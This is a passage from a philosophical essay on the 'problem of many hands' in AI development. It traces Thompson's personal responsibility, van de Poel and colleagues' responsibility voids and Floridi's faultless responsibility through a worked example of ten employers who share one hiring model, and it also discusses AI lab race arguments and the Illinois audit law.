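# The problem of many hands in AI development: Thompson, van de Poel and colleagues, and Floridi

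## 1980: Thompson asks which official is to blame

The problem of many hands is the difficulty of holding any individual responsible for an outcome to which many people contributed. Dennis F. Thompson, a political theorist then at Princeton University, set it out in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). Many officials draft, advise on, approve and carry out a government policy, and when it goes badly each of them can blame the others. The phrase alludes to "dirty hands", an older puzzle about whether politicians must sometimes do things that would be wrong in private life. Thompson complains in *The Problem of Many Hands* (2004) that writers on dirty hands tend to picture a leader who gathers the information and carries out the decision alone.

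AI products also pass through many hands. A designer builds an AI model or tool, a deployer puts it into a product or organisation, and a user operates it or acts on its output. An AI engineer interviewed for *No One to Blame* (2026) said it is "difficult to point the finger at someone" when such a system fails. Blaming the system itself does not help much. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (2023) treats talk of transferring moral responsibility to software as a way for people and institutions to avoid their own.

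Responsibility here mostly means moral responsibility, which is what a person deserves blame or credit for. Legal responsibility is what a court or regulator can enforce, and it can be broader or narrower than moral responsibility. A law can make a manufacturer pay for a defect nobody could have noticed. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) warns that an AI developer can also protect itself from liability in ways that are still morally risky. Thompson adds that one official can be more to blame than another without owing a proportionately larger share of the compensation.

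Responsibility can also be backward-looking or forward-looking. Backward-looking responsibility concerns what has already happened and takes forms such as blame or a duty to compensate. Forward-looking responsibility is a duty to make sure that something happens or to prevent it. Thompson began with blame and decades later proposed a mostly forward-looking remedy.

### The person at the top, or everyone

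Under the hierarchical model, the person highest in the chain of authority is responsible for the outcome. Thompson holds that this distorts the idea of responsibility. People at the top often could not have prevented what went wrong, so the model either punishes them unfairly or lets them "take responsibility" without facing consequences. In *Designing Responsibility*, Thompson (2017) extends this point from governments to large organisations generally, and quotes his own 1980 remark on officials who announce that they accept full responsibility. The announcement makes the leader look courageous and reassures the public that someone is in charge, but it also tends to end the argument, "effectively blocking further inquiry" into what everyone else did.

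The collective model spreads responsibility over the whole group, or assigns it to the organisation as a single body. Either all the members are equally blameworthy or none of them are, so an official who opposed the policy at every meeting is treated the same as the one who wrote it. Even when the organisation is held responsible, people inside it bear the cost of a fine and have to carry out the reforms. Thompson (2014), in *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, accepts fining organisations but objects to holding *only* organisations responsible.

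### Cause, knowledge and choice

Thompson instead proposes personal responsibility, which has a causal and a volitional criterion. The causal criterion requires that the person's act or omission was a cause of the outcome, and the volitional criterion requires that the person did not act in ignorance or under compulsion. Causation is only a threshold, but knowledge and freedom come in degrees, so they can make one person more responsible than another.

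The same two criteria appear in writing on AI. *Responsible AI and Its Stakeholders* (2020) lists five conditions for blame (moral agency, causality, knowledge, freedom and wrongdoing) and identifies causality and knowledge as the conditions most in doubt for AI developers.

Under the usual test of causation, the but-for test, someone is a cause of an outcome if it would not have happened but for what they did. Passing this test establishes little, since a great many people pass it in a large oil spill. Thompson borrows the philosopher Joel Feinberg's distinction between one causal factor among many and *the* cause that an investigator cites. Whom the investigator cites depends partly on what we expect of people in their positions. An oil executive may have contributed less to a spill than the workers on the rig, and still be a main cause if the contribution was a dereliction of duty. Thompson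 also advises describing the outcome narrowly, for example as the skipping of the usual safety precautions when drilling the well, which somebody did, rather than as "the environmental harm", which no particular person caused.

Another excuse is that someone else would have done it. Suppose any of three clerks, Ann, Ben and Carla, would have signed an unlawful order, and Ann signs it. Ann says that Ben would have signed it if she hadn't. This clears Ann only by moving the responsibility to Ben, but Ben could have said the same about Carla, and Carla about Ann. If the excuse works for one clerk, it works for all three, and nobody is responsible for the unlawful order. Thompson rejects the excuse because it leads to this result.

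A critic can reject the argument's premise that somebody must be responsible. Ibo van de Poel, Lambèr Royakkers and Sjoerd Zwart, who redefined the problem in 2015, allow that sometimes nobody is. A utilitarian might also resist the argument. The philosopher Charles Taliaferro (2017), answering a reader's question, notes that utilitarians care about net consequences, so if nobody can prevent an injury, it may be an open question who brings it about. But the clerks could have prevented the injury as a group. None of them could have stopped the order alone, but it would have been stopped if all three had refused.

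To block the excuse, Thompson amends the but-for test, drawing on the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and A. M. Honoré. An act counts as a cause if it *would have been* necessary for the outcome had no other sufficient act been present. If two officials leak the same secret on the same morning, neither leak was necessary, since the other would have done the damage. But each leak would have been necessary without the other, so both officials are causes.

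"I did not know" is a better excuse, but only when the ignorance is neither deliberate nor negligent. For Thompson, executives are negligent if they should have known that mistakes of a certain kind were probable, as they are when everyone has strong incentives to finish fast. They need not have foreseen that a particular crew would skip a particular procedure. *Commercial AI, Conflict, and Moral Responsibility* (2024) applies a similar standard to AI, arguing that developers of civilian systems bear some initial responsibility for military uses they never wanted, because those uses are reasonably foreseeable. Taking active steps to make such uses less likely might absolve them.

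"I had no choice" is rarely literally true. It usually means that the official did not choose which options were available, like Aristotle's sea captain, who must throw the cargo overboard or lose the ship. Thompson treats this as a reason to spell out the options. American regulators perhaps had to let oil companies take the greater risks of deep-water drilling, but they still had the authority to make the companies spend more on safety.

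### Ten employers and one hiring model

A constructed example shows where these criteria work and where they are hard to apply. Ten employers each use an AI tool to screen the same 1,000 qualified applicants, and each tool wrongly rejects 20% of them. The vendor that built the tool is the designer, the employers are deployers, and the recruiters who act on the results are users. Because Thompson wants to hold individuals responsible, each employer here stands for the one manager who chose its tool, and the vendor stands for the one executive who decides how to sell it.

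If the ten tools err independently, the chance that all ten reject a given applicant is 0.2^10. Out of 1,000 applicants, about 0.0001 people would be rejected by all ten, which in practice means nobody. If all ten employers use one shared model, it makes the same mistakes for each of them, and all ten reject the same 200 people.

In both cases, each employer wrongly rejects 200 people, so the total stays at 2,000 wrongful rejections and only their distribution changes. This is a problem for the advice to describe outcomes narrowly. The description "this employer wrongly rejected this applicant" identifies a responsible person, but it leaves out the harm specific to the shared model, which is that the same people lose every chance they had.

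The table shows the expected number of people rejected by all ten employers, and by at least eight, when some employers switch to independent tools.

| Tools in use | Rejected by all ten | Rejected by at least eight |
|---|---|---|
| Ten independent tools | 0.0001 | 0.08 |
| One shared model | 200 | 200 |
| One employer switches | 40 | 200 |
| Two employers switch | 8 | 200 |
| Three employers switch | 1.6 | about 98 |

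Suppose the harm is being rejected by all ten employers. If one employer switches, it will accept 80% of the 200 people, and only 40 will still be rejected by all ten. Each employer's choice therefore determines whether the other 160 suffer the harm, so the ordinary but-for test is enough to identify each of the ten as a cause.

But an applicant whom eight employers out of ten have turned away is hardly better off. If that counts as the harm, the number stays at 200 even if one or two employers switch. Each manager can truthfully say that choosing another tool would have changed nothing. The amended test is needed here, but its main formula doesn't quite fit, because it concerns a rival act sufficient by itself and no single rejection is sufficient to make eight. In a note, Thompson gives a better wording, also from Hart and Honoré, in which a cause can be "a necessary element in some set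 of conditions" connected with the harm. Any eight of the ten rejections together produce the harm, and each is necessary to its set because without it there would be only seven. Each of the ten employers belongs to some such set, so all ten are causes.

The volitional criterion then separates them. A hiring manager normally cannot see which software other companies have bought, and may not know that nine others rely on the same model. The vendor's executive knew from the customer list that the customers shared one model, and could have warned them or varied the tool between them. The executive is therefore the most responsible person in the example. The managers may still be responsible. One who chose the tool because the vendor advertised it as the market leader had good reason to suspect that rivals were using it. Having a large number of applications would not count as compulsion if a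 manager could have had someone read a sample of the rejected ones.

### "Others will build it anyway"

The vendor might reply that if it had not sold the model to all ten employers, a competitor would have. Leading AI companies make a version of this argument about the technology as a whole. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, builds AI even though it says the technology may be one of the most dangerous in history. In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), the company describes this as a bet that "if powerful AI is coming regardless", it is "better to have safety-focused labs at the frontier" than to leave the frontier to developers who care less about safety.

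The argument has affected what Anthropic promises. The company had committed to pausing if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts, but it dropped that commitment in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes one executive as saying that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* argues that if one developer paused while others went on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", though the company concedes that this situation has not yet arisen.

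This argument starts from the same claim as the clerks' excuse, that the thing will happen anyway, but it is a justification. Someone who excuses an act admits that it was bad but denies the blame, while someone who justifies it accepts responsibility but denies that it was bad. The distinction comes from the philosopher J. L. Austin, whose essay on excuses Thompson cites. Thompson's own illustration is reportedly Kurt Gerstein, an SS officer who stayed in his post to keep a worse man out of it. Wikisum's *Thompson*, a set of anonymous student notes on the 1980 article, records that Thompson thought "someone else would have done worse" could be acceptable where "someone else would have done it" was not.

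Anthropic says "better", so it is offering a justification, and pointing out that the excuse clears everybody does not refute it. But a justification carries a heavier burden of proof. Every company in a race can say that the others would go ahead without it, but they cannot all be safer than whoever would take their place, and the least careful certainly isn't. Whether a given company's participation is better depends on how it compares with its rivals and on whether it makes them move faster. If it does, the company is partly causing what it describes as "coming regardless". Whether it speeds up its rivals looks like the crux, and the company's sincerity doesn't settle that question.

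Anthropic has accepted some of the burden. When it relies on the argument that its systems add relatively little to a danger other developers impose anyway, it commits to publishing a comparison with its competitors, and to saying so when it thinks a model poses significant risks in absolute terms. This is the right sort of evidence, although the company being judged compiles it.

The excuse "we had no choice" is weaker here. Semafor reports that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have suggested that no single AI company could slow down without help from regulators. But in April 2026 Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remains free to pause development whenever it considers that appropriate. Like the sea captain, it faces a choice between unattractive options, and others can ask it to explain its choice.

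### Overseers with names

Even after every bad excuse has been rejected, individual wrongdoing may not account for all of the harm. Thompson concedes that in large disasters the harm exceeds the sum of what individuals did wrong. The same is true in the hiring example, where ten managers made ten ordinary purchases and 200 qualified people got no interviews.

Thompson's remedy is to ask who is responsible for the organisation's design. Asking this about the past brings the problem back, because some of the designers have left and the people who knew about the flaw may not have been the ones with the power to fix it. He therefore turns to what he calls prospective design responsibility. Investigators first work out which parts of a failure were individual errors and which were defects of structure. Somebody then appoints specific people to monitor the structure and to change it or recommend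 changes. If they neglect this and disaster follows, "we will know whom to blame", however many others contributed.

An investigation has to examine what individuals did, even if nobody wants to punish them. The commission on the attacks of September 11, 2001 declined to assign individual blame and wrote sentences such as "Information was not shared". Thompson objects that a reader who wanted to fix the problem could not tell who had failed to share the information or whose job needed to be redesigned.

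Overseers have to be independent and knowledgeable. These requirements mirror the volitional criterion, because an independent overseer does not act under compulsion and a knowledgeable one does not act in ignorance. But the two requirements conflict. As Thompson puts it, "Knowing more may require depending more." Much of what an overseer needs to know comes from years inside the organisation and from friends who still work there.

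His clearest case is the credit rating agencies before the financial crisis that began in 2007. Their analysts knew that securities with top ratings were worth almost nothing, but the banks that sold the securities chose and paid the agencies, and an agency that gave a poor rating could expect to lose the client. Thompson favours a proposal that the US Senate adopted but lawmakers dropped from the final bill. An independent board would have assigned an agency to each new security, and the bank would have paid the agency whatever the rating.

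*Sharing the Fame but Taking the Blame* (2024), an economics paper, identifies a further difficulty with naming one responsible person. In its model, naming one person stops team members from coasting on a shared reputation, but only if everyone else on the team is safe from sanctions. Thompson wants to name overseers and still hold everyone else to account. The model concerns teams, not outside regulators, so it may not apply to his proposal, but it suggests that the two aims can interfere with each other.

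Illinois law now requires something close to Thompson's overseer for AI. Governor JB Pritzker signed the measure on July 6, 2026, making Illinois the first state to require independent audits of large AI developers, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a developer that has annual revenue above $500 million and builds the most computationally intensive models must hire an outside auditor every year from January 1, 2028. The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the Act's safety requirements, including the safety framework the developer wrote. A lead auditor signs the report.

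The Act is fairly demanding about what auditors know. They must have demonstrated competence and access to experts in the safety of such models, and they may see unredacted documents. It is unclear whether enough of these people exist. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* estimates that the 2028 start leaves about a year and a half to build the expertise, and the obvious place to find it quickly is among people who have worked for the developers.

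The Act makes auditors only partly independent of developers. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the findings. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, and nothing in the audit provisions stops it from choosing a different one the following year. This puts auditors under the same pressure that rating agencies faced. A board that assigned auditors, of the kind Thompson favoured, would relieve that pressure, but the Act does not provide for one.

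This law would not help the 200 applicants in any case, because its safety framework covers catastrophic risks, such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries in a single incident. Hiring models would need a separate overseer, and whoever created one would face the same tension. The vendor's own compliance officer can look up how many employers share the model, but works for a company that earns more with each employer that signs. A public official has no financial stake in those contracts, but would first have to obtain the customer list.

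## 2012 to 2015: When a group is responsible but no member is

Thompson looks for the individuals who are to blame and rejects their bad excuses, but sometimes every individual has a good excuse. Ibo van de Poel, a philosopher at Delft University of Technology, and several colleagues examined this possibility in a 2012 article on climate change, a harm that many people contribute to and no single person controls. They defined the problem of many hands as a gap in the distribution of responsibility that may be morally problematic. Whether a gap is a problem depends on why people distribute responsibility. A gap may be the right result if the purpose is to punish only those who deserve it, but it is a problem if the purpose is to stop the harm, because nobody has the job of stopping it.

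An essay from E-International Relations quotes the article's phrase that "nobody is (in some sense) responsible for climate change" and objects that this way of thinking leads to paralysis. But the qualifier "in some sense" matters. Van de Poel and Sand point out in *Responsibility beyond Control* (2023) that although no individual is responsible for the whole of climate change, individuals still have duties concerning it, such as helping to bring about collective agreements.

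In *Moral Responsibility and the Problem of Many Hands* (2015), van de Poel, Royakkers and Zwart gave a stricter definition. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, they hold that the problem occurs when it is reasonable to hold a collective morally responsible for an outcome but not to hold any of the individuals responsible.

The 2015 definition describes a different problem from Thompson's, which is the difficulty of identifying who is responsible. Suppose one of six engineers knowingly disabled a safety check, and somebody has since deleted the log, so nobody can find out which engineer is responsible. In *Moral Responsibility and Mechanism Design*, the philosopher Martin van Hees describes a project on cases like this, where responsible individuals exist but evidence is missing or too expensive to gather. Better records would help in these cases, but not in those that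 meet the 2015 definition, where even a complete account of what everyone did and knew would not identify a responsible person. Van Hees and Matthew Braham call such an outcome a responsibility void. The contrast with Thompson is less sharp than this suggests, because he wrote that identification is difficult "even in principle", but he meant his criteria to overcome that difficulty.

The 2015 definition also leaves out some cases that trouble Thompson, because it excludes any case in which even one member is responsible, however much of the harm remains unaccounted for. *Responsibility Gaps* (Da Silva 2024) discusses disasters such as the Exxon Valdez oil spill, in which some individuals are responsible but their responsibility seems too small for the harm.

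### Five meanings, five problems

In *Risk and Responsibility*, van de Poel and Nihlén Fahlquist (2013) list nine meanings of "responsible". Four mostly describe facts, such as who caused something or who is in charge. The other five are normative. Two of these concern the future. Responsibility as a virtue is the disposition to act responsibly, and responsibility as an obligation is a duty to ensure something, such as a bus company director's duty to ensure that passengers travel safely. The other three concern the past. After a crash, the director may be accountable (obliged to explain what happened), blameworthy (a proper target of blame) or liable (obliged to repair the damage or pay for it).

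Blame has the strictest conditions. *Responsible AI and Its Stakeholders* lists five, including knowledge and freedom. Van de Poel and Sand add that blame requires a kind of control, a condition they take from the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. The act must come from the person's own capacity to respond to reasons, and the outcome must depend in the right way on the act.

Holding someone accountable requires less than blaming them. If somebody slaps you, you may ask why, because you have reason to suspect that they could control it. If they had a seizure, you should not blame them, but it was still fair to ask. Hart thought that people are morally liable only for what they are to blame for, while Honoré thought that causing the damage is sometimes enough. A person can be obligated to bring about a result only if they know a process that would achieve it and can monitor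 that process and step in so that it works under normal circumstances. The bus company's director must hire qualified drivers and have the buses inspected, but need not be able to prevent every accident in a storm.

The 2015 definition therefore gives a template:

*Group C is responsible for outcome X, and no member i of C is responsible for X.*

"Responsible" must have the same meaning for the group and for its members. Each of the five meanings therefore gives a separate problem, and an outcome can raise one without raising the others. For example, somebody may owe an explanation for a crash even if nobody is to blame for it. The template fits responsibility as a virtue least well, because a virtue belongs to a person's character and isn't directly about an outcome. For virtue, it makes most sense as a complaint that a group should have taken up a matter but none of its members was inclined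 to.

### Three votes against a pay cut

In 2007 the philosopher Philip Pettit published the best-known argument that voids exist. In his example, three workers in an employee-owned firm must decide whether to take a pay cut to buy a safety device. Under the firm's rules they vote separately on three questions, and the pay cut goes ahead if a majority answers yes to each.

| | Is the danger serious? | Would the device work? | Is the pay cut bearable? | Own view of the pay cut |
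|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | No | Against |
| B | Yes | No | Yes | Against |
| C | No | Yes | Yes | Against |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | Against |

All three workers oppose the pay cut, but the firm adopts it. If the spouses of the less well-off workers complain that the cut is unfair, each worker can reply that they opposed it and could not foresee the result of the voting procedure. Pettit concludes that the spouses can blame only the group.

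In *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, Braham and van Hees (2009) call such "in principle" conclusions "too quick". On their account, a person is responsible for an outcome if they acted autonomously, their conduct was a cause of it, and they had a reasonable opportunity to do otherwise. All three workers' votes were causes of the pay cut. Each question passed by two votes to one, so if A had voted that the danger was not serious, there would have been no cut.

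The dispute therefore depends on whether A could reasonably have voted against A's own belief. Pettit is right that no worker is responsible if nobody may vote insincerely, but if everybody may, all three are responsible, since each could have voted no on everything. Pettit doesn't say which he assumes. Braham and van Hees are reluctant to ask people, especially experts chosen for their knowledge, to misreport their beliefs about facts, but they think insincere voting may be acceptable when people disagree about values or interests.

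Even this halfway position would remove the void. Whether the danger is serious and whether the device works are factual questions, but whether a pay cut is bearable is at least partly a matter of interests. B and C both said it was, and either could have stopped the cut by saying it wasn't. So B and C would be responsible, and A, who had already said no, would not.

Ignorance is a better defence for the workers. Braham and van Hees assume that everyone knows which combinations of votes produce which outcomes, whereas Pettit's workers say they could not foresee the procedure's effect. Still, anyone who had read the rules would know that voting no on any question could only make the pay cut less likely.

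The drawback of removing voids is that it can fragment responsibility, making people responsible for different features of the same outcome. In *Voids or Fragmentation*, Braham and van Hees prove that a procedure that never leaves a void must sometimes do this unless it has a dictator, someone who can force any outcome they like. In their example, a hiring committee splits evenly among Ben and Alice, who work on social choice theory, and Charlie, an econometrician. The chair breaks the tie for Ben and is the only one responsible for every feature of the outcome. The member who voted for Alice is responsible for the department's hiring a social choice theorist but not for its hiring a man, and the reverse is true of the member who voted for Charlie.

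They accept fragmentation as the lesser evil, but concede that their reasons for thinking voids rare are "not very convincing" outside committees. Two friends who forget to arrange a meeting place may guess differently and miss each other, though neither had a better option. AI companies and their customers are often more like these friends than like a committee, because no shared procedure connects their decisions.

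### What kind of group are the ten employers?

Van de Poel and colleagues distinguish three kinds of collective. An organised group, such as a single AI laboratory, has an aim that its members can achieve only together and a structure for pursuing it. In a joint action, people share an aim without forming one organisation, as when a designer and a deployer adapt a model for a hospital together. An occasional collection has no common aim, but it is reasonable to expect its members to organise or act together to avoid harm or do good. The reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews complains that the book does not explain what makes an aim "irreducibly collective". This omission matters less for occasional collections, which have no such aim.

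The ten employers in the screening example are an occasional collection, rivals who happened to buy the same tool. They could still compare notes on their software and give rejected applicants a second look. Whether we can reasonably expect this of them depends on what they could find out. If they could not have discovered the shared model even by asking one another, it makes no sense to blame them as a group either. The case then doesn't meet the template's first condition, that the group is responsible, and the 200 applicants had bad luck as far as the employers are concerned.

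Suppose the employers could have found out, and the harm is that at least eight of them rejected the same 200 qualified people. Each employer's control over this harm is in doubt, because the harm would have occurred even if that employer had decided differently. Van de Poel and Sand discuss a case with the same structure, from the philosopher Gunnar Björnsson. Three people, unaware of one another, each pour a substance into a lake, and any two of the doses are enough to poison it. None of the three seems to have enough control under Fischer and Ravizza's test. Van de Poel and Sand think this is wrong and suggest a weaker test, under which a person has enough control if their act makes a difference in at least one scenario. They admit this test may be too weak. Each employer passes it, because its rejection of an applicant is decisive when exactly seven others reject that applicant.

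The table gives a verdict for each meaning of responsibility, first for the ten managers alone and then for the managers and the vendor's executive together.

| Meaning | Ten managers alone | Vendor's executive included |
|---|---|---|
| Virtue | Void unless somebody takes up the problem | Void unless somebody takes up the problem |
| Obligation | Void | No void |
| Accountability | No void | No void |
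| Blameworthiness | Void if no manager had reason to suspect the shared model | No void |
| Liability | Void only if liability requires blame and nobody is to blame | No void |

The void in obligation is the hardest for the managers to escape. At least three managers would have to act to bring anyone below eight rejections, so they can prevent the harm only as a group. Each manager has a smaller duty to check their own tool, but that doesn't guarantee that the harm is prevented. The vendor's executive could do far more by varying the tool between customers.

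Blame depends on knowledge. Braham and van Hees argue that when herders ruin a common pasture, every herder who helped cause the damage is responsible, since each could have grazed fewer animals. The managers would be in a similar position if they had known they were all using the same model. If they didn't know and had no reason to ask, their ignorance excuses each of them, even though they would have found the problem by pooling their information.

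Accountability still applies because it requires little. Anyone may ask a manager why they bought the tool and whether anybody checked its rejections. Liability depends on whether causing the harm is enough, which Hart and Honoré dispute. If it is, each employer owes some repair to the applicants it wrongly rejected, and could start by interviewing them.

Whether there is a void also depends on who counts as a member of the group. If the group includes the executive, most of the voids disappear, because one person had the knowledge and the means. A company could therefore create an apparent void by defining the group narrowly enough to exclude itself.

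### Sharing out the work

The book's remedies are meant to prevent voids by giving individuals responsibilities in advance. Sjoerd Zwart's chapter, on distributing responsibility in networks, follows the farmers, agricultural organisations, Dutch ministry and European authorities involved in a manure-processing plant. The case is a useful comparison for AI because no single organisation involved in the plant could assign responsibilities to everyone. The reviewer, however, found the case hard to follow and doubted that many readers would care about it.

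Neelke Doorn's chapter proposes that the people involved develop a fair procedure for allocating responsibilities. It borrows two ideas from the political philosopher John Rawls. In reflective equilibrium, people adjust their principles and their judgements about particular cases until the two fit together. In an overlapping consensus, people with different moral outlooks support the same arrangement for different reasons.

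The reviewer objects that people who disagree about what makes a distribution fair may not agree on any fair distribution, or may agree only on points that don't settle the question at hand. The ten employers could easily run into this problem. A consequentialist, who judges arrangements by their results, might want the vendor to monitor shared errors because it can do so most cheaply. Someone who thinks duties should follow benefits might assign the work to the employers, who saved money by not reading applications. They could still agree on an interim arrangement, such as having the vendor report the errors and the employers review the rejections. But the procedure cannot guarantee agreement, and a deadlock would leave the void in place.

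The book suggests that a consequentialist could give a duty to whoever is best placed to carry it out. The reviewer replies that this person may have something more valuable to do, which a consequentialist would also have to count.

Jessica Nihlén Fahlquist's chapter is about responsibility as a virtue. A responsible person voluntarily takes on obligations and uses judgement when they conflict, which requires care, moral imagination and practical wisdom. Professional education would therefore have to select for and develop these qualities alongside technical skill. Such a person might notice that the ten employers use the same model before anyone was assigned to check. But virtue is unreliable as the only safeguard, because it leaves a gap wherever such a person is missing.

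### Taking responsibility before having control

Van de Poel and Sand (2018), in *Varieties of responsibility*, note that holding innovators responsible for a product's failures also reduces their willingness to learn about its defects and to take responsibility for what comes next. A vendor that expects blame for shared errors has a reason not to measure them. Van de Poel and Sand still see a place for backward-looking responsibility. They emphasise accountability, virtue and a willingness to take responsibility, and argue that the different kinds of responsibility need not conflict.

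Their 2023 chapter explains how a person can take on responsibility for something they do not yet control. A resident worried about dangerous traffic, for example, cannot install speed bumps. Others could not reasonably make the resident responsible for road safety, but the resident can take on that responsibility and then seek the means to fulfil it, perhaps by organising neighbours or running for the city council. Unlike the leaders whom Thompson criticises for "taking responsibility" without facing consequences, the resident acquires two new obligations, to make the road safe and to gain enough control to do so.

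Taking on such a responsibility is usually praiseworthy but not required. Van de Poel and Sand say it can become obligatory depending on how serious and urgent the problem is, whether someone has or can acquire unique abilities to deal with it, and how closely they are connected to it. All of these considerations give the vendor's executive the strongest duty to act. A manager who discovers the shared model also gains a reason to contact the other nine, even though they may not answer. But a new responsibility can crowd out existing ones, and gaining more control can create new risks.

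In *Shared Responsibility for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Buddeberg (2026) extends forward-looking responsibility to nearly everyone, drawing on the philosophers Karl-Otto Apel and Iris Marion Young. Apel held that people who communicate with one another are jointly responsible for discovering common problems, discussing them and making sure that somebody has the task of solving them. Young, writing about sweatshops, argued that everyone whose actions help sustain an unjust structure shares responsibility for changing it, with tasks that depend on their position and power.

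Buddeberg compares the workers who label data for AI systems with the sweatshop workers Young discusses, and concludes that liability for particular damage does not cover injustices of this kind. Companies, users, workers and citizens must keep examining how people build and use AI and whether the rules that govern it are just, because both the technology and the rules keep changing.

This resembles the collective model that Thompson rejects, except that it does not blame everyone equally and blame isn't its main purpose. Its practical weakness is that a responsibility everybody shares gives no particular manager a reason to act before the others do. Apel's requirement that somebody receive each task helps with this and brings the proposal closer to Thompson's named overseers. Buddeberg also concedes that many people will probably follow their own interests, and that large AI companies influence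 the public debate that is supposed to hold them to account, but replies that the duty to oppose injustice does not depend mainly on the chance of success.

Young claims, surprisingly, that the victims share this responsibility too, because they often know things that others do not. Each of the 200 rejected applicants knows about all ten of their rejections, which no manager does. If enough of them compared their results, they could show that the employers were making the same mistakes, even without the vendor's customer list. Still, asking them to investigate their own mistreatment seems unfair, and they have little power to change it.

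## 2013 to 2018: Floridi's responsibility without fault

In the screening example, 200 qualified people got no interviews, regardless of what anyone knew or intended. Luciano Floridi, a philosopher of information, starts with the people affected, then works back to who should answer for what happened to them. He laid the groundwork for this approach in a paper published in print in 2013.

*Distributed Morality in an Information Society* (Floridi, 2012) begins with a puzzle about knowledge. One person knows that either the car is in the garage or Jill has taken it. Another knows only that the car is not in the garage. Neither knows that Jill has the car, but it follows from what they know together. Floridi thinks good and evil can arise in the same way, from interactions that are each morally neutral or too slight to matter. He calls the result a distributed moral action.

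Most of Floridi's early examples are of small actions that add up to something good. The Co-operative Bank in Britain gave Oxfam 25p for every £100 customers spent on an Oxfam credit card, and between 1994 and 2007 these cards raised £3 million for the charity. Harm can build up in the same way. A driver who speeds usually causes no accident because everyone else is careful, but if enough drivers speed, people get hurt.

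Whether the screening example qualifies depends on how bad a single wrongful rejection is. Buying a screening tool is neutral. Turning away a qualified applicant is a small wrong, but Floridi counts anything below a threshold of moral relevance as neutral. Someone who thinks a 20% error rate is already serious will say that only the extra harm of ten rejections falling on the same person is distributed.

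### What Alice and Bob did not mean

In *Faultless responsibility*, Floridi (2016) asks who is responsible for outcomes that people cause together without necessarily intending them. If Alice means to cause *a*, Bob means to cause *b*, and *a* and *b* together cause *C*, it doesn't follow that Alice and Bob mean to cause *C*. In Floridi's terms, intention is not closed under causal implication, meaning that people can intend the causes without intending the effect. The same is true of one person acting alone. If Alice opens a window and the draught wakes a baby, she may not have meant to wake it.

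Traditional ethics, as Floridi describes it, aims to reward and punish individuals. Rewards and punishments should guide people's choices, and they would seem random if people received them for things they never intended. A traditional moralist therefore looks for somebody who intended *C*, finds that neither Alice nor Bob did, and concludes that nobody is responsible. Floridi accepts this reasoning but rejects its premise that ethics is only about judging agents and their intentions.

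This describes traditional ethics too narrowly. People also blame one another for carelessness, which Thompson's volitional criterion already covers. If Alice could have foreseen the combined effect of her act and Bob's, she can be responsible for *C* without any new theory. Floridi's proposal matters most when nobody could reasonably have foreseen *C*, but holding people responsible also seems least fair in those cases.

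### Judging the result first

Floridi writes that ethics can focus on the agent, the action, or the patient, his term for whoever or whatever receives the action. He compares these to the cook, the cooking and the cooked. Virtue ethics focuses on the agent's character, while theories of duty and of consequences focus on the action. Floridi prefers to start with the patient.

Floridi shows that this is possible without intentions by using a finite state automaton, a simple scheme, like a vending machine's, that moves from one state to another depending on the input. His has four states, of which he stipulates that one is bad, two are neutral and one is good. Someone who saw only the states changing, without knowing who had pressed which button or why, could still tell whether things had got better or worse.

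This is easy to accept, but it only shows that we can evaluate an outcome without considering anyone's intentions. Floridi goes further and holds agents responsible for the outcome, using "responsible" in a thin sense in which an agent is answerable for a state if it is a causal source of that state. This is close to what van de Poel calls accountability. Floridi is inconsistent about blame. He describes these agents as open to blame and praise, but later says the aim is to prevent evil, not to blame or punish anyone.

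### Five steps and three borrowed ideas

His procedure has five steps, which would run as follows in the screening example.

1. Identify the distributed moral action: the same 200 people lose every chance they had.
2. Identify the network of agents that caused it: the vendor, the ten employers and their recruiters.
3. Make every agent in the network equally and maximally responsible by default.
4. Correct the outcome, perhaps by varying the tool between employers.
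5. Repeat until the outcome is acceptable.

In the third step, the vendor's executive and the ten managers are each responsible for the whole outcome, no matter how many others share that responsibility. There can therefore be no responsibility void, at least in Floridi's thin sense of "responsibility". A manager who had a good excuse against blame still has it.

The third step, back propagation, is named after a method for training neural networks. A neural network passes signals forward through its layers to produce an output. During training, an algorithm compares the output with the desired one and works backwards, adjusting the connections that produced the error. Floridi treats a society as a network of this kind. People's interactions produce an outcome, responsibility for it passes back to all of them, and laws, codes of conduct and incentives change how they act.

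The analogy fits badly in one respect, because real back propagation does not treat all connections as equally and maximally at fault. It adjusts each by a different amount, depending on how much a slight change to that connection would change the error. The result of a similar calculation for the ten employers would depend on how the harm is described. If the harm is rejection by all ten, every employer would receive part of the correction. If it is rejection by at least eight, the vendor would receive all of it, because no employer can change the result by switching alone.

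Floridi borrows the idea of strict liability from law, which makes people pay for harm they caused whether or not they were at fault. It typically applies to keepers of animals and makers of defective products. A claimant has to show only that the harm occurred and that the person's conduct caused it. Courts sometimes hold a company liable for what its employees did, but Floridi leaves responsibility with each agent in the network instead of moving it to the network as a whole.

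The third concept Floridi borrows is common knowledge, from logic. A fact is common knowledge in a group when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. A public announcement can make a fact common knowledge. If people know beforehand that they will all have to answer for *C*, they have a reason to restrain themselves and one another, which may prevent *C*.

This is the most persuasive part of the proposal when applied to the ten employers. Ignorance was the managers' best excuse, and the rule gives them a reason to inform themselves. A manager who expects to answer for shared errors will ask the vendor, before signing, how many rivals use the same model.

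An agent can override the default by showing that they took no part in the interactions, in which case they bear no responsibility. Other agents may turn out to be responsible to a lesser degree.

### Three cyclists and four boats

Floridi illustrates this with two decisions of the Dutch Supreme Court. Dutch traffic rules allow two cyclists to ride side by side but not three. In 1948 the court held that when a third cyclist joins a pair, all three are entirely responsible, not only the newcomer, because each could very easily correct the situation. Dutch cyclists therefore avoid joining a pair, and those already riding in one watch for a third.

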